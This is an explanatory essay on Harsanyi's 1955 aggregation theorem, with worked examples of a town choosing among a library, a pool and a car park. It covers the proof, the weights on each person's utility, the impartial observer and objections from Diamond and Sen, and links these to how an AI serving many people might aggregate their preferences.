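# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the case for an AI that sums people's utilities

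## Utility, unanimity and the problem of adding people's preferences

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, is a result in welfare economics about how many people's preferences combine into one ranking for the group. Roughly, if the group and each of its members choose consistently among gambles, and the group follows its members wherever they all agree, then the group ranks its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi thought the theorem gave a modern foundation to utilitarianism, the view that the better outcome is the one with the greater total well-being, counting everyone's equally. More than half a century later, some writers on artificial intelligence took the theorem as a reason for an AI acting on humanity's behalf to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

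The utilitarians lacked an argument of this kind. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good that an act does to each person and subtract the bad. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never justified adding people's good over combining it in other ways, and that John Stuart Mill did not even say explicitly that he was adding. Whether Harsanyi supplied the argument depends on what exactly he was adding up.

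### Choosing among lotteries

Economists call a list of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a lottery. A certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish gambles like roulette, where the game fixes the probabilities and everyone uses the same ones, from gambles like horse races, where each bettor has his own opinion of the odds. Harsanyi's theorem is about gambles of the first kind.

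Suppose a town has one vacant plot, on which it can build a library, a swimming pool or a car park. Ana, a resident, likes the library best and the car park least. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (vNM for short) proved what follows if someone's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, which economists now usually state as four.

1. Completeness. Of any two lotteries, Ana prefers one or is indifferent between them. She never finds them impossible to compare.
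2. Transitivity. If she likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
3. Continuity. Since the pool lies between the library and the car park in her ranking, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to her as the pool for certain. No outcome is so dreadful that the slightest risk of it spoils every gamble.
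4. Independence. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does so when each becomes part of a larger gamble with the same third ingredient. Say the town tosses a coin, and on tails it builds the car park whatever happens. What Ana would choose for heads should not depend on that.

Independence is the most important of the axioms. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi used a version of the axioms by the economist Jacob Marschak. He called continuity almost trivial, but regarded Marschak's counterpart of independence as the decisive step from a ranking to a measurable quantity. He conceded that real people sometimes break the axioms, for example because they love danger. In such cases, he proposed using the preferences a person would have with perfect information and perfect logic.

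### From gambles to numbers

We can build a utility function for Ana by assigning 1 to her best outcome, the library, and 0 to her worst, the car park. To find the pool's number, suppose she must choose between the pool for certain and a gamble that gives her either the library or the car park. She chooses the pool when the chance of the library is 60 per cent, chooses the gamble when it is 80 per cent, and is indifferent at 70 per cent, so u(pool) = 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a point of indifference exists.

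These numbers determine Ana's every other choice among the three outcomes. Take a lottery with an even chance of the pool or the car park. Ana is indifferent between the pool and a 70 per cent chance of the library with the car park otherwise, so by independence she can swap one for the other inside the lottery, which becomes a 35 per cent chance of the library and a 65 per cent chance of the car park. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the library, with the car park otherwise, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance. That chance is also the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's number times its probability, here 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. A person's vNM utility is a function whose expected value ranks lotteries as that person does.

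The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we replace u by 10u + 3, the library gets 13, the pool 10 and the car park 3. The expected value of the lottery above rises from 0.35 to 6.5, and that of a 40 per cent chance of the library rises from 0.4 to 7. Ana's preference stays the same because multiplying by 10 makes every gap ten times as large, and adding 3 raises every lottery's expected value by 3, since the probabilities sum to one. Any replacement au + b with a positive also preserves her preferences, and, as Mongin and Pivato note, no other replacement preserves the expected-utility formula. Squaring, for instance, leaves the three buildings in the right order (1, 0.49, 0) but puts the 60 per cent gamble above the pool, which Ana rejects.

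A vNM utility is therefore unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as temperature is on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. The ratios between utility gaps don't depend on that choice, so the gap between car park and pool is always seven tenths of the gap between car park and library.

### Adding two people

Ben wants the car park most and the library least, and he is indifferent between the pool and a 60 per cent chance of the car park. If his scale also runs from 0 to 1, the pool gets 0.6. The obvious next step is to add his numbers to Ana's.

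| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ana's numbers × 10 | Sum with Ben's numbers × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Pool | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Each of the three buildings wins under one of the three sums, though nobody's preferences have changed. The winner depends on the units used for each person's numbers. Adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers wouldn't change the winner, because every total would rise by 100. Using a 0-to-1 scale for both people isn't neutral, because it assumes that Ana's whole range, from worst outcome to best, matters as much as Ben's. That is odd if Ben hardly cares what the town builds and Ana badly needs somewhere to study.

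Judging whether one person gains more than another is an interpersonal comparison. In his dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He distinguishes comparing levels (is Ana better off than Ben?) from comparing differences (would Ana gain more than Ben?). A utilitarian needs to compare differences, because one cannot add utilities in different units. John Rawls, whose theory of justice focuses on the worst-off, needs to compare levels, at least when he defines the worst-off by their utility.

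### When everyone agrees

Some judgments about a group seem to need no comparison between people, because nobody objects to them. Economists state these judgments as conditions named after Vilfredo Pareto. Under Pareto indifference, if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Under weak Pareto, if every individual strictly prefers one lottery to another, so does the group. Strong Pareto combines Pareto indifference with the condition that if somebody prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. Greaves states strong Pareto in terms of what is good for people. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Pareto indifference follows from applying the "at least as good" part in both directions.

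A town's ranking can satisfy some of these conditions and violate others. A town that copies Ana's ranking satisfies Pareto indifference and weak Pareto, but it violates strong Pareto whenever Ana is indifferent between two options and Ben is not. A town that reverses Ana's ranking satisfies Pareto indifference but violates weak Pareto whenever everyone strictly prefers one option to another.

These conditions apply to more choices when lotteries are included. Ana and Ben rank the three buildings in opposite orders, so they disagree about every choice between two buildings. But both prefer the pool for certain to a coin toss between the library and the car park, because their utilities for the pool, 0.7 and 0.6, both exceed the toss's expected utility of one half. By weak Pareto, the town must also prefer the pool to the toss. All three sums in the table satisfy this requirement, however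 else they differ.

### Preference and well-being

Everything so far rests on what Ana and Ben would choose, but utilitarians care about how well their lives go. The word "utility" has been used for both. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), Arthur Pigou complained that some economists used it for both the satisfaction a person gets and the strength of the desire beforehand, without distinguishing them. The two can differ because people sometimes want things that don't bring the satisfaction they hoped for.

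People also want things that have little to do with their own lives. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow observed that there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke over his own grounds and his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa. He argued that deciding which preferences count is already a value judgment.

Even if Ana is well informed and cares only about her own life, her vNM utility may not match her well-being. An ordinal measure gives only the order of outcomes, while a cardinal one also gives meaning to the size of the differences between them. Choosing a scale on which those differences have meaning is called cardinalization, and gambles supply one such scale. The difference in Ana's utility between the car park and the pool (0.7) is larger than the difference between the pool and the library (0.3), which means she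 prefers the pool to a coin toss between the other two. Harsanyi thought it an advantage of vNM utility that its differences have a meaning in behaviour. But perhaps the pool would improve Ana's life exactly half as much as the library would, and she refuses the toss because she is cautious. Her well-being numbers would then be 1, 0.5 and 0, which the vNM theorem allows. Greaves explains that vNM utility and well-being must put outcomes in the same order if the ranking behind the utility is a ranking of what is better for the person, but the ratios of the differences between outcomes can vary between the two measures.

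Ranking the buildings by well-being instead of vNM utility can reverse the result. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Ana's and Ben's units of well-being match, and that the pool is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben. The pool then totals 0.9 against 1 for either of the other buildings, which makes it the worst of the three, although it is the best by summed vNM utility on the original scales. A town that maximised expected total well-being would choose the coin toss over the pool, even though both residents prefer the pool. Most of the later dispute over Harsanyi is about whether well-being has a scale that exists independently of gambles, which his sum could fail to measure.

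### Welfare economics before 1955

Lionel Robbins had persuaded much of his profession to avoid such sums. He rejected a familiar argument for redistribution, that each extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) replied that if two observers disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask A or watch him choose, but if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, no test will settle it. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people," he wrote. He allowed that people make such comparisons every day and that a society may have good reason to treat its members as equally capable of satisfaction, but he argued that they cannot claim the authority of science for doing so.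 *Values in Economic Science* traces the rise of the New Welfare Economics, which from 1939 did without interpersonal comparisons. Unanimity alone, however, leaves most policy undecided. Abolishing a tax on one commodity might, with suitable compensation, benefit everybody, but many compensation schemes would do that, and someone has to choose among them. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson accepted this and used a "social welfare function" that each person could shape by his own ethical values. According to Harsanyi's 1955 paper, economists generally agreed on only one restriction on this function, that social welfare should rise when someone gains and nobody loses.

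Arrow then asked whether any rule could turn individuals' rankings into a ranking for society. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war so that each option comes first once, second once and third once, a majority can prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament. Arrow set five conditions for an acceptable rule: it yields a consistent ranking for every admissible combination of individual rankings; an option that rises in individuals' rankings does not fall in society's; the choice among a set of options depends only on how people rank those options; no result is fixed in advance regardless of what people want; and nobody is a dictator. Together these imply weak Pareto. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options, a result he developed at book length in 1951.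 He assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare, so the rule could use only rankings, and his options involved no risk. Harsanyi's theorem starts from people's rankings of lotteries, which can be represented by the numerical utilities that Arrow left out.

### One AI for many people

Whoever builds a single AI powerful enough to affect everyone has the town's problem on a larger scale. The effects of its actions are uncertain, so almost anything it does is a gamble, and if its choices among gambles satisfy the four axioms, a single vNM function describes them. But the people it is meant to serve disagree, as Ana and Ben do. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, but the difficulty would remain wherever those wishes still conflicted. The decision analyst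 Ralph Keeney studied how to derive one vNM utility function for a group from its members' functions. His group function explicitly requires interpersonal comparisons, and he suggested who should make them. The builder of an AI cannot avoid that question by agreeing with Robbins that the comparisons are unscientific, because any weighted sum the system maximises already sets a rate for trading Ana's gains against Ben's.

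## Harsanyi's 1955 theorem and how its proof works

Take a group of n people, each with a vNM utility function, u₁ for the first person and so on up to uₙ. Suppose that the group's own ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms, so that it too has a vNM utility function, W. If the group also respects Pareto indifference, there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and a number b such that, for every outcome,

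W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights. The constant b adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a choice. The equation holds for lotteries as well as for certain outcomes, because taking expected values preserves it. The converse also holds. If a group's utility has this form and nobody's expected utility differs between two lotteries, the sum can't differ either. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) therefore states the theorem as an equivalence. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights are equal, or even positive.

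In the notes to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi explained that by social preferences he always meant one individual's judgments about social welfare, so "the group" need not be a committee. He called these judgments a person's ethical preferences and distinguished them from the same person's subjective preferences. A man may disapprove of an unequal distribution of income that benefits him and still prefer it, or even fight for it, which Harsanyi thought morally regrettable but not illogical. In the town with the vacant plot, the ranking can therefore be that of a mayor who asks what would be best for Ana and Ben, regardless of what he would like built.

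### Lotteries as points on a plane

Suppose the plot could also become a playground, which Ana and Ben each value at 0.5. Each option gives a pair of utilities, with Ana's first: (1, 0) for the library, (0.7, 0.6) for the pool, (0, 1) for the car park and (0.5, 0.5) for the playground. We can mark these pairs as points on a graph. A lottery also has a point, given by the two residents' expected utilities. A coin toss between the library and the pool is at (0.85, 0.3), halfway between them, and any lottery between two options lies on the straight line between them, closer to the more likely one.

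The proof first uses Pareto indifference. A coin toss between the library and the car park is at (0.5, 0.5), the same point as the playground. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the toss and the playground, so the mayor must be too. The same holds for any two lotteries that share a point. The mayor's utility for a lottery therefore depends only on its point, and we can write it as f(point). This step assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Danan and colleagues note that if people have their own beliefs about the odds, this kind of aggregation is impossible unless those beliefs coincide.

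Next, the mayor satisfies the vNM axioms, so his utility for a lottery is its expected utility. If he assigns a utility of 4 to one option and 8 to another, he assigns 6 to a coin toss between them and 7 to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of the second. On the graph paper, f therefore changes at a constant rate along any straight line between two attainable points.

It remains to show that f changes in the same way everywhere on the paper. Let four attainable points P, Q, R and S be the corners of a parallelogram, in that order, so that the step from P to Q has the same length and direction as the step from S to R. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross at their midpoints, so a coin toss between P and R lands on the same point as a coin toss between Q and S. The mayor's utility is therefore the same for both tosses, which gives f(P) + f(R) = f(Q) + f(S), or f(Q) − f(P) = f(R) − f(S).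 So a given step, say 0.1 more for Ana with no change for Ben, adds the same amount to the mayor's utility wherever it starts. Let a₁ be the amount added per unit of Ana's utility, and a₂ the amount per unit of Ben's. We can reach any point by a step in Ana's direction and then one in Ben's, so the mayor's utility there is a₁ times Ana's utility plus a₂ times Ben's plus a constant. Mathematicians call such a function affine. With more people the points have more coordinates, but the argument is the same.

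Suppose the mayor has never thought about weights. He simply gives the car park 0 and the library 1, and he finds the pool as good as the library, so it also gets 1. Solving the three equations gives

W = 2 × (Ana's utility) + 1 × (Ben's utility) − 1.

The pool, for instance, gets 1.4 + 0.6 − 1 = 1. In effect, the mayor counts a unit of Ana's utility twice as much as a unit of Ben's. The playground must get 0.5. If he gave it 0.8, he would prefer the playground to a coin toss between the library and the car park, although both residents are indifferent between the playground and the coin toss. He may have a reason for this preference, such as a dislike of gambling with public land, but if that reason doesn't give Ana or Ben a preference too, Pareto indifference rules it out.

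### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

The parallelogram argument works only if the points spread out over an area. If Ana and Ben had exactly the same tastes, all the points would lie on one line. Harsanyi's original proof failed to cover such cases.

His proof separates the contributions of different people. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an intuitive argument that relies on the same separation. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit he or she likes, and the other gets a coconut. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the gambles, so the gambles are equally good overall.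 If two coconuts have a value of zero, the value of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" equals the value of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus that of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Each of the last two values depends on what one person gets, so the total is the sum of a value for Ann and a value for Bob.

The argument needs an outcome in which Ann gets her apple and Bob gets a coconut. That is possible with fruit, but a town can't build the library for Ana alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe Harsanyi's unstated assumption as, roughly, that individuals' outcomes can be freely recombined. They credit the philosopher Michael Resnik with first pointing it out, in 1983. Harsanyi made it explicit only in 1992.

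d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, identify the missing assumption as a condition called independent prospects: for every individual, there are two lotteries between which that individual alone is not indifferent. This is less demanding than free recombination, and the town satisfies it. Compare the pool with a lottery that gives a 40 per cent chance of the library and a 60 per cent chance of the car park. Ben's utility is 0.6 either way, but Ana gets 0.7 from the pool and only 0.4 from the lottery. If the lottery has a 70 per cent chance of the library instead, Ana is indifferent between it and the pool, and Ben isn't.

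The theorem holds without either assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list proofs from the 1980s by Peter Fishburn, Kim Border, Stephen Selinger, and Thierry Coulhon with Philippe Mongin. Fishburn gave his in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, which cites Resnik's paper. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor had already shown in 1979, four years before Resnik's complaint, that the condition was unnecessary.

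Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof for a finite number of outcomes, inspired by one of the economist Peter Hammond's. Treat each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and suppose that the group's utility function W is not a weighted sum of the individuals' lists plus a constant. Subtract from W the weighted sum plus constant that comes closest to it, and call the remainder w. Because no other weighted sum plus constant is closer to W, w is perpendicular to every individual's list and to the constant list (1, 1, …, 1). Now start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same chance, and add a small positive multiple of w to the probabilities. They still add up to one, because w is perpendicular to the constant list, and nobody's expected utility changes, because w is perpendicular to each individual's list. But the group's expected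 utility rises, because W is the sum of w and a list perpendicular to w. The group therefore prefers the new lottery although every individual is indifferent, which contradicts Pareto indifference. So W is a weighted sum of the individuals' lists plus a constant.

The mayor who gave the playground a utility of 0.8 illustrates the contradiction. If he takes a little probability from the playground and divides it equally between the library and the car park, Ana's and Ben's expected utilities stay the same, but his own falls.

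Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard Harsanyi's assumption as harmless in ethics, where one can consider outcomes that are merely logically possible. This is reasonable for a general theory of what is good. But the assumption requires the mayor to rank arrangements that the town could never build, and it affects whether the weights are unique.

### The sign of the weights

Suppose two people face three possible outcomes. X gives them utilities (1, 0), Y gives (0, 1) and Z gives (0.4, 0.4). An egalitarian group might score each outcome by the utility of the worse-off person and choose the lottery with the highest expected score. X and Y score 0 and Z scores 0.4, so the group prefers Z to a coin flip between X and Y, which always leaves one person with a utility of 0. But both people prefer the flip to Z, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

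This group violates weak Pareto, but it satisfies the axioms of the theorem. Its rule is a vNM utility function, with values 0, 0 and 0.4. On these three outcomes it also respects Pareto indifference, for the trivial reason that no two different lotteries over X, Y and Z give both people the same expected utilities. So the group's utility must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and it is:

lower utility = 2 − 2u₁ − 2u₂.

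Both weights are negative, so the apparently egalitarian group ranks lotteries over X, Y and Z as if it wanted to minimize people's total utility.

| Group's rule | Weights | X | Y | Z | Coin flip between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two utilities | −2, −2 (plus 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| First person's utility | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Plain sum | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
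| First person counts triple | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |

To exclude negative weights, we need a stronger condition than Pareto indifference. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato summarizes the results that the economist John Weymark set out in 1991. If the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every individual does, its utility can be written with weights that are zero or positive. If it also respects strong Pareto, the weights can all be positive. If independent prospects holds, each person has a preference between some pair of lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between, so the group's ranking of that pair depends entirely on that person's weight. Strong Pareto rules out a negative weight, which would make the group prefer the lottery the person likes less, and a zero weight, which would make the group indifferent.

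Weak Pareto lies in between. It rules out the first row of the table, because both people strictly prefer the flip to Z, but it allows the second, in which the group copies one person's preferences. More generally, if everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of lotteries the same way, weak Pareto implies that W can be written with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Harsanyi mentioned in a 1955 note that a further postulate is needed to formally rule out negative weights.

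No weighted sum with positive weights ranks Z first. At least one of the two weights is at least half their total, so X or Y scores at least half the total, while Z scores only 0.4 of it. On a graph, Z lies below the line from X to Y. The pool lies above the line from the library to the car park, so some weights rank it first.

The lower-utility group satisfied Pareto indifference only because there were so few outcomes. With a fourth outcome, O, which gives (0, 0), the group violates it. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of X, a 40 per cent chance of Y and a 20 per cent chance of O gives each person an expected utility of 0.4, the same as Z. Both people are indifferent between the lottery and Z, but the group assigns the lottery 0 and Z 0.4. No weighted sum of the two people's utilities, whatever the signs of the weights, reproduces the group's ranking.

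The group could instead work out each person's expected utility first and then look at the lower one. The coin flip then gets 0.5 and beats Z, as both people want. But X and Y still get zero each, so the group is indifferent between X and Y yet strictly prefers a coin flip between the two to either one. That violates independence, under which it should be indifferent between X, Y and any gamble on the two. An egalitarian group therefore violates Pareto if it looks at the worse-off person in each outcome, and expected utility theory if it looks at the person with the worse prospects.

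### When the weights are unique

The theorem doesn't need independent prospects, but this condition makes the weights unique. If it holds, only one set of weights fits the group's ranking for given individual utility functions, though all the weights can be multiplied by the same positive number. The mayor's weights of 2 and 1 are equivalent to 20 and 10, but not to 3 and 1.

Suppose Cara moves to town and has exactly the same utilities as Ana. If A, B and C are Ana's, Ben's and Cara's utilities, the mayor's function could be written as 2A + B, A + B + C, or 3A + B − C. These are all the same function, so his choices can't show which weights are right. The last version gives Cara a negative weight even though the mayor respects strong Pareto, because strong Pareto guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits.

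This can also happen when two people's utilities differ. If the only options were the library and the car park, Ben's utility would always be one minus Ana's, and weights of 2 and 1 would give the same ranking as weights of 1 and 0. With four options, independent prospects can hold for at most three people, because any further person's utilities are a combination of the others' and a constant. The weights for a town of three thousand can therefore be unique only if the ranking covers a great many outcomes, including, for each resident, lotteries that matter to nobody else.

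Since the unit of Ben's utility is arbitrary, even a unique weight of 1 doesn't by itself tell us how much the mayor cares about him. The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from the theorem and need additional axioms to determine them. In another note, Harsanyi conceded that his postulates allow other considerations to influence the relative weights. He thought more postulates could rule this out only to the extent that comparisons of utility have an objective basis, independent of value judgments.

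Because the group's ranking must be complete, the group has to use a single weighting of people's utilities. Danan and colleagues relaxed the completeness axiom. If Ana and Ben can compare all lotteries but the mayor may find some incomparable, and he never goes against a unanimous judgment, his ranking corresponds to a set of weightings. He ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every weighting in the set does. A mayor who was unsure whether Ana should count twice as much as Ben or half as much could still prefer the coin flip to Z, because the flip is better under both weightings, but he would not rank X against Y.

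### The impartial observer

Harsanyi wanted equal weights, and he relied on a different argument for them. He proposed that a person makes a moral judgment about society when he chooses as he would if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, calls this Harsanyi's version of the "veil of ignorance", the phrase that Rawls made famous. *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (Harsanyi, 1953) sketched the argument in a few lines, and the 1955 paper restated it. William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945.

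In 1955 Harsanyi explicitly required the observer to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their income and circumstances. For example, a mayor who can't swim should ask how good the pool is for Ana, who loves swimming, rather than how much he would enjoy it with his own tastes if he lived in her house on her salary. Harsanyi later called this the principle of acceptance, which requires the observer's preferences to agree with Ana's when he imagines being her.

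To the observer, X is a gamble with an even chance of being the first person, with utility 1, and an even chance of being the second, with utility 0, so its expected utility is 0.5. Y and the coin flip between X and Y also have an expected utility of 0.5, while Z has 0.4. With n people, the observer's expected utility is the average of their utilities. For a fixed population, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum.

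But the calculation assumes that the first person's 1 and the second person's 1 are equally good to the observer, and the principle of acceptance doesn't guarantee that. It guarantees only that the observer orders lotteries as Ana does when he imagines being Ana, and as Ben does when he imagines being Ben. By the uniqueness of vNM utility, his utility for being Ana with a given building is a positive multiple of her utility plus a constant, and his utility for being Ben is a positive multiple of Ben's plus another constant. Equal chances give both people the same factor of one half, but they don't determine the multiples, which depend on whether the observer would rather be Ana with the library or Ben with the car park, and by how much. If being Ben with the car park instead of the library is ten times as big an improvement to him as being Ana with the library instead of the car park, then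 Ben's numbers count ten times as much. The sum has equal weights only after the observer has put everyone's utility in the same units.

Harsanyi himself compared the aggregation theorem with his impartial observer argument. In a passage that Mongin quotes, he conceded that the theorem yields "a lesser amount of philosophically interesting information about the nature of morality", but thought it had the advantage of resting on much weaker assumptions, which he called almost trivial. An opponent of the impartial observer argument can deny that morality has anything to do with imagining oneself as someone else, whereas the theorem requires only unanimity and consistent choice among gambles. Mongin explains that the theorem cannot establish equal weights because it considers a single set of individual preferences. A requirement to treat people alike would have to specify what happens to the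 group's ranking when people exchange preferences, which involves more than one set.

The 1955 paper contained a third argument, based on work by the economist Marcus Fleming, that doesn't use probabilities. It assumes instead, roughly, that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report Harsanyi's claim that critics could refute his case for utilitarianism only by showing that all three theorems fail to support it. Mongin is less impressed by this strategy, because using the arguments to support one another sometimes made it unclear what each established. He thinks the aggregation theorem would lose significance if it needed a separate argument to justify comparisons between people.

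Economists and philosophers were slow to take up either theorem. Mongin and Pivato attribute this partly to the fact that the papers did not obviously belong to either welfare economics or social choice theory. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), the theorems were first praised as pathbreaking, and then Amartya Sen criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. Weymark later developed Sen's objection that vNM numbers need not measure the well-being that utilitarians add up.

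### Imagining oneself with another's tastes

Harsanyi's way of comparing people's utilities came from the same exercise in imagination, and he formalised it in his dictionary entry. Ana's utility depends on her resources and on the psychological characteristics that make her enjoy them more or less than Ben would. If R lists all of a person's psychological characteristics, which result from genes, education and life experience, then a single function V(resources, R) gives the utility of any person in any situation. V is the same for everyone because whatever distinguishes Ana from Ben is already in R. Comparing Ana in the library with Ben in the car park therefore means comparing two values of V.

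Nobody knows V, and Harsanyi admitted that we have to use our own imperfect estimates of it and expect significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures. But he insisted that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. He thought the difficulties were small for ordinary commodities and for the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. He found some cultural tastes harder to judge. If a group of people claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art that leaves him cold despite his best efforts, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves. He considered such cases too rare to matter for most moral and political decisions.

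Robbins claimed that no test can settle comparisons of satisfaction. Harsanyi replied in 1955 that we settle them by the ordinary rules of evidence. If two people don't differ in any way we can observe, we have no grounds to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same income. He called the rule against supposing this the principle of unwarranted differentiation, and said that breaking it violates inductive rather than deductive logic. A second rule, the principle of unwarranted correlation, forbids assuming that an observable difference, such as sex, affects people's capacity for satisfaction when there's no evidence that it does. Harsanyi thought this rule somewhat less cogent, because once people differ in one way, it is less unnatural to suppose that they differ in another.

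These principles support a default assumption that similar people get similar satisfaction. Robbins had objected only to calling such an assumption science. So he and Harsanyi disagreed about whether the assumption is an inference from the evidence, as Harsanyi believed, or a decision about how to treat people. Observing how people gamble won't settle this because, as Harsanyi noted, two people with identical preferences among lotteries may still have different levels of utility. Those preferences don't fix the zero or the unit of either person's scale.

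Harsanyi had another argument for readers who remained sceptical of comparing different people's utilities. Decision theorists had shown that a rational person must act as if he assigned numerical probabilities to hypotheses, even where the evidence gives no objective basis for them. Harsanyi argued that someone whose choices are rational and impartial must likewise act as if he made quantitative comparisons of utility between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome took the aggregation theorem to presuppose such comparisons, Richard Jeffrey took them to follow from it, and Jacob Nebel recently argued that it neither presupposes nor implies them. They agree with Nebel and think Harsanyi held the same view.

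We can't tell from the mayor's weights how he compares Ana's and Ben's gains, or whether he compares them at all. He acts as if moving from the car park to the library were worth twice as much to Ana as the reverse move is to Ben. He may believe that, but he would rank every lottery the same way if he thought the two moves equally valuable and cared more about Ana, or if he had never compared the two residents.

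## Objections from economists and philosophers, 1967 to 1991

A critic of the aggregation theorem can reject one of its assumptions, or accept them all and deny that they support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made both objections in papers published from 1969 to 1986. He rejected the assumption that a group's ranking must satisfy independence. He took the case against it from Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper.

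### Tossing a coin for the allotment

Suppose the town has one free allotment, which both Ana and Ben want. In outcome X Ana gets it, and their utilities are (1, 0). In outcome Y Ben gets it, and their utilities are (0, 1). The mayor has no reason to favour either of them, so he is indifferent between X and Y. Diamond thought the mayor should toss a coin rather than simply give the allotment to Ana, because the toss gives Ben a "fair shake", whereas X gives him no chance.

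A weighted sum that ranks X and Y equally must rank a coin toss between them equally too, because the independence axiom lets the mayor replace Y with X in the toss, which then yields X either way. Unanimity doesn't decide between X and the toss, because Ana prefers X and Ben prefers the toss. Diamond concluded that a group's ranking need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility, even if each member's does. According to Mongin and Pivato, the economist Robert Strotz had used the same or a very similar example in 1958.

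Relaxing independence a little won't help the mayor. Suppose he accepts only that if two gambles have equally good results on heads, and equally good results on tails, then the gambles are equally good. On heads, Ana gets the allotment whether he tossed for it or gave it to her outright. On tails the results are Y and X, which he ranks equally. So he must again be indifferent between tossing and giving it to her. Anyone who agrees with Diamond therefore has to deny that the value of a gamble depends only on how good and how likely its possible results are.

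Sen at first criticized Diamond's example. Mongin and Pivato cite his 1970 observation that it is compelling only if we can compare Ana's and Ben's levels of utility, while a sum requires only comparisons of differences. Adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers changes nothing for the utilitarian, but X becomes (1, 100) and Y becomes (0, 101). If these numbers are levels, Ben is already so well off that he no longer seems to be owed an even chance of the allotment. Diamond can answer by supposing that Ana and Ben are equally well off, since his objection needs only one case.

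### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi defended independence in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (Harsanyi, 1974), which he circulated in 1974 and published in 1975. In the subtitle he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", and he thought they had none. By Bayesian rationality he meant the maximisation of expected utility. His reason, given briefly in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977), was that in deciding what is in the common interest "we should surely follow at least as high standards of rationality" as in looking after our own interests. He later argued in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi, 1978) that the axioms are "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

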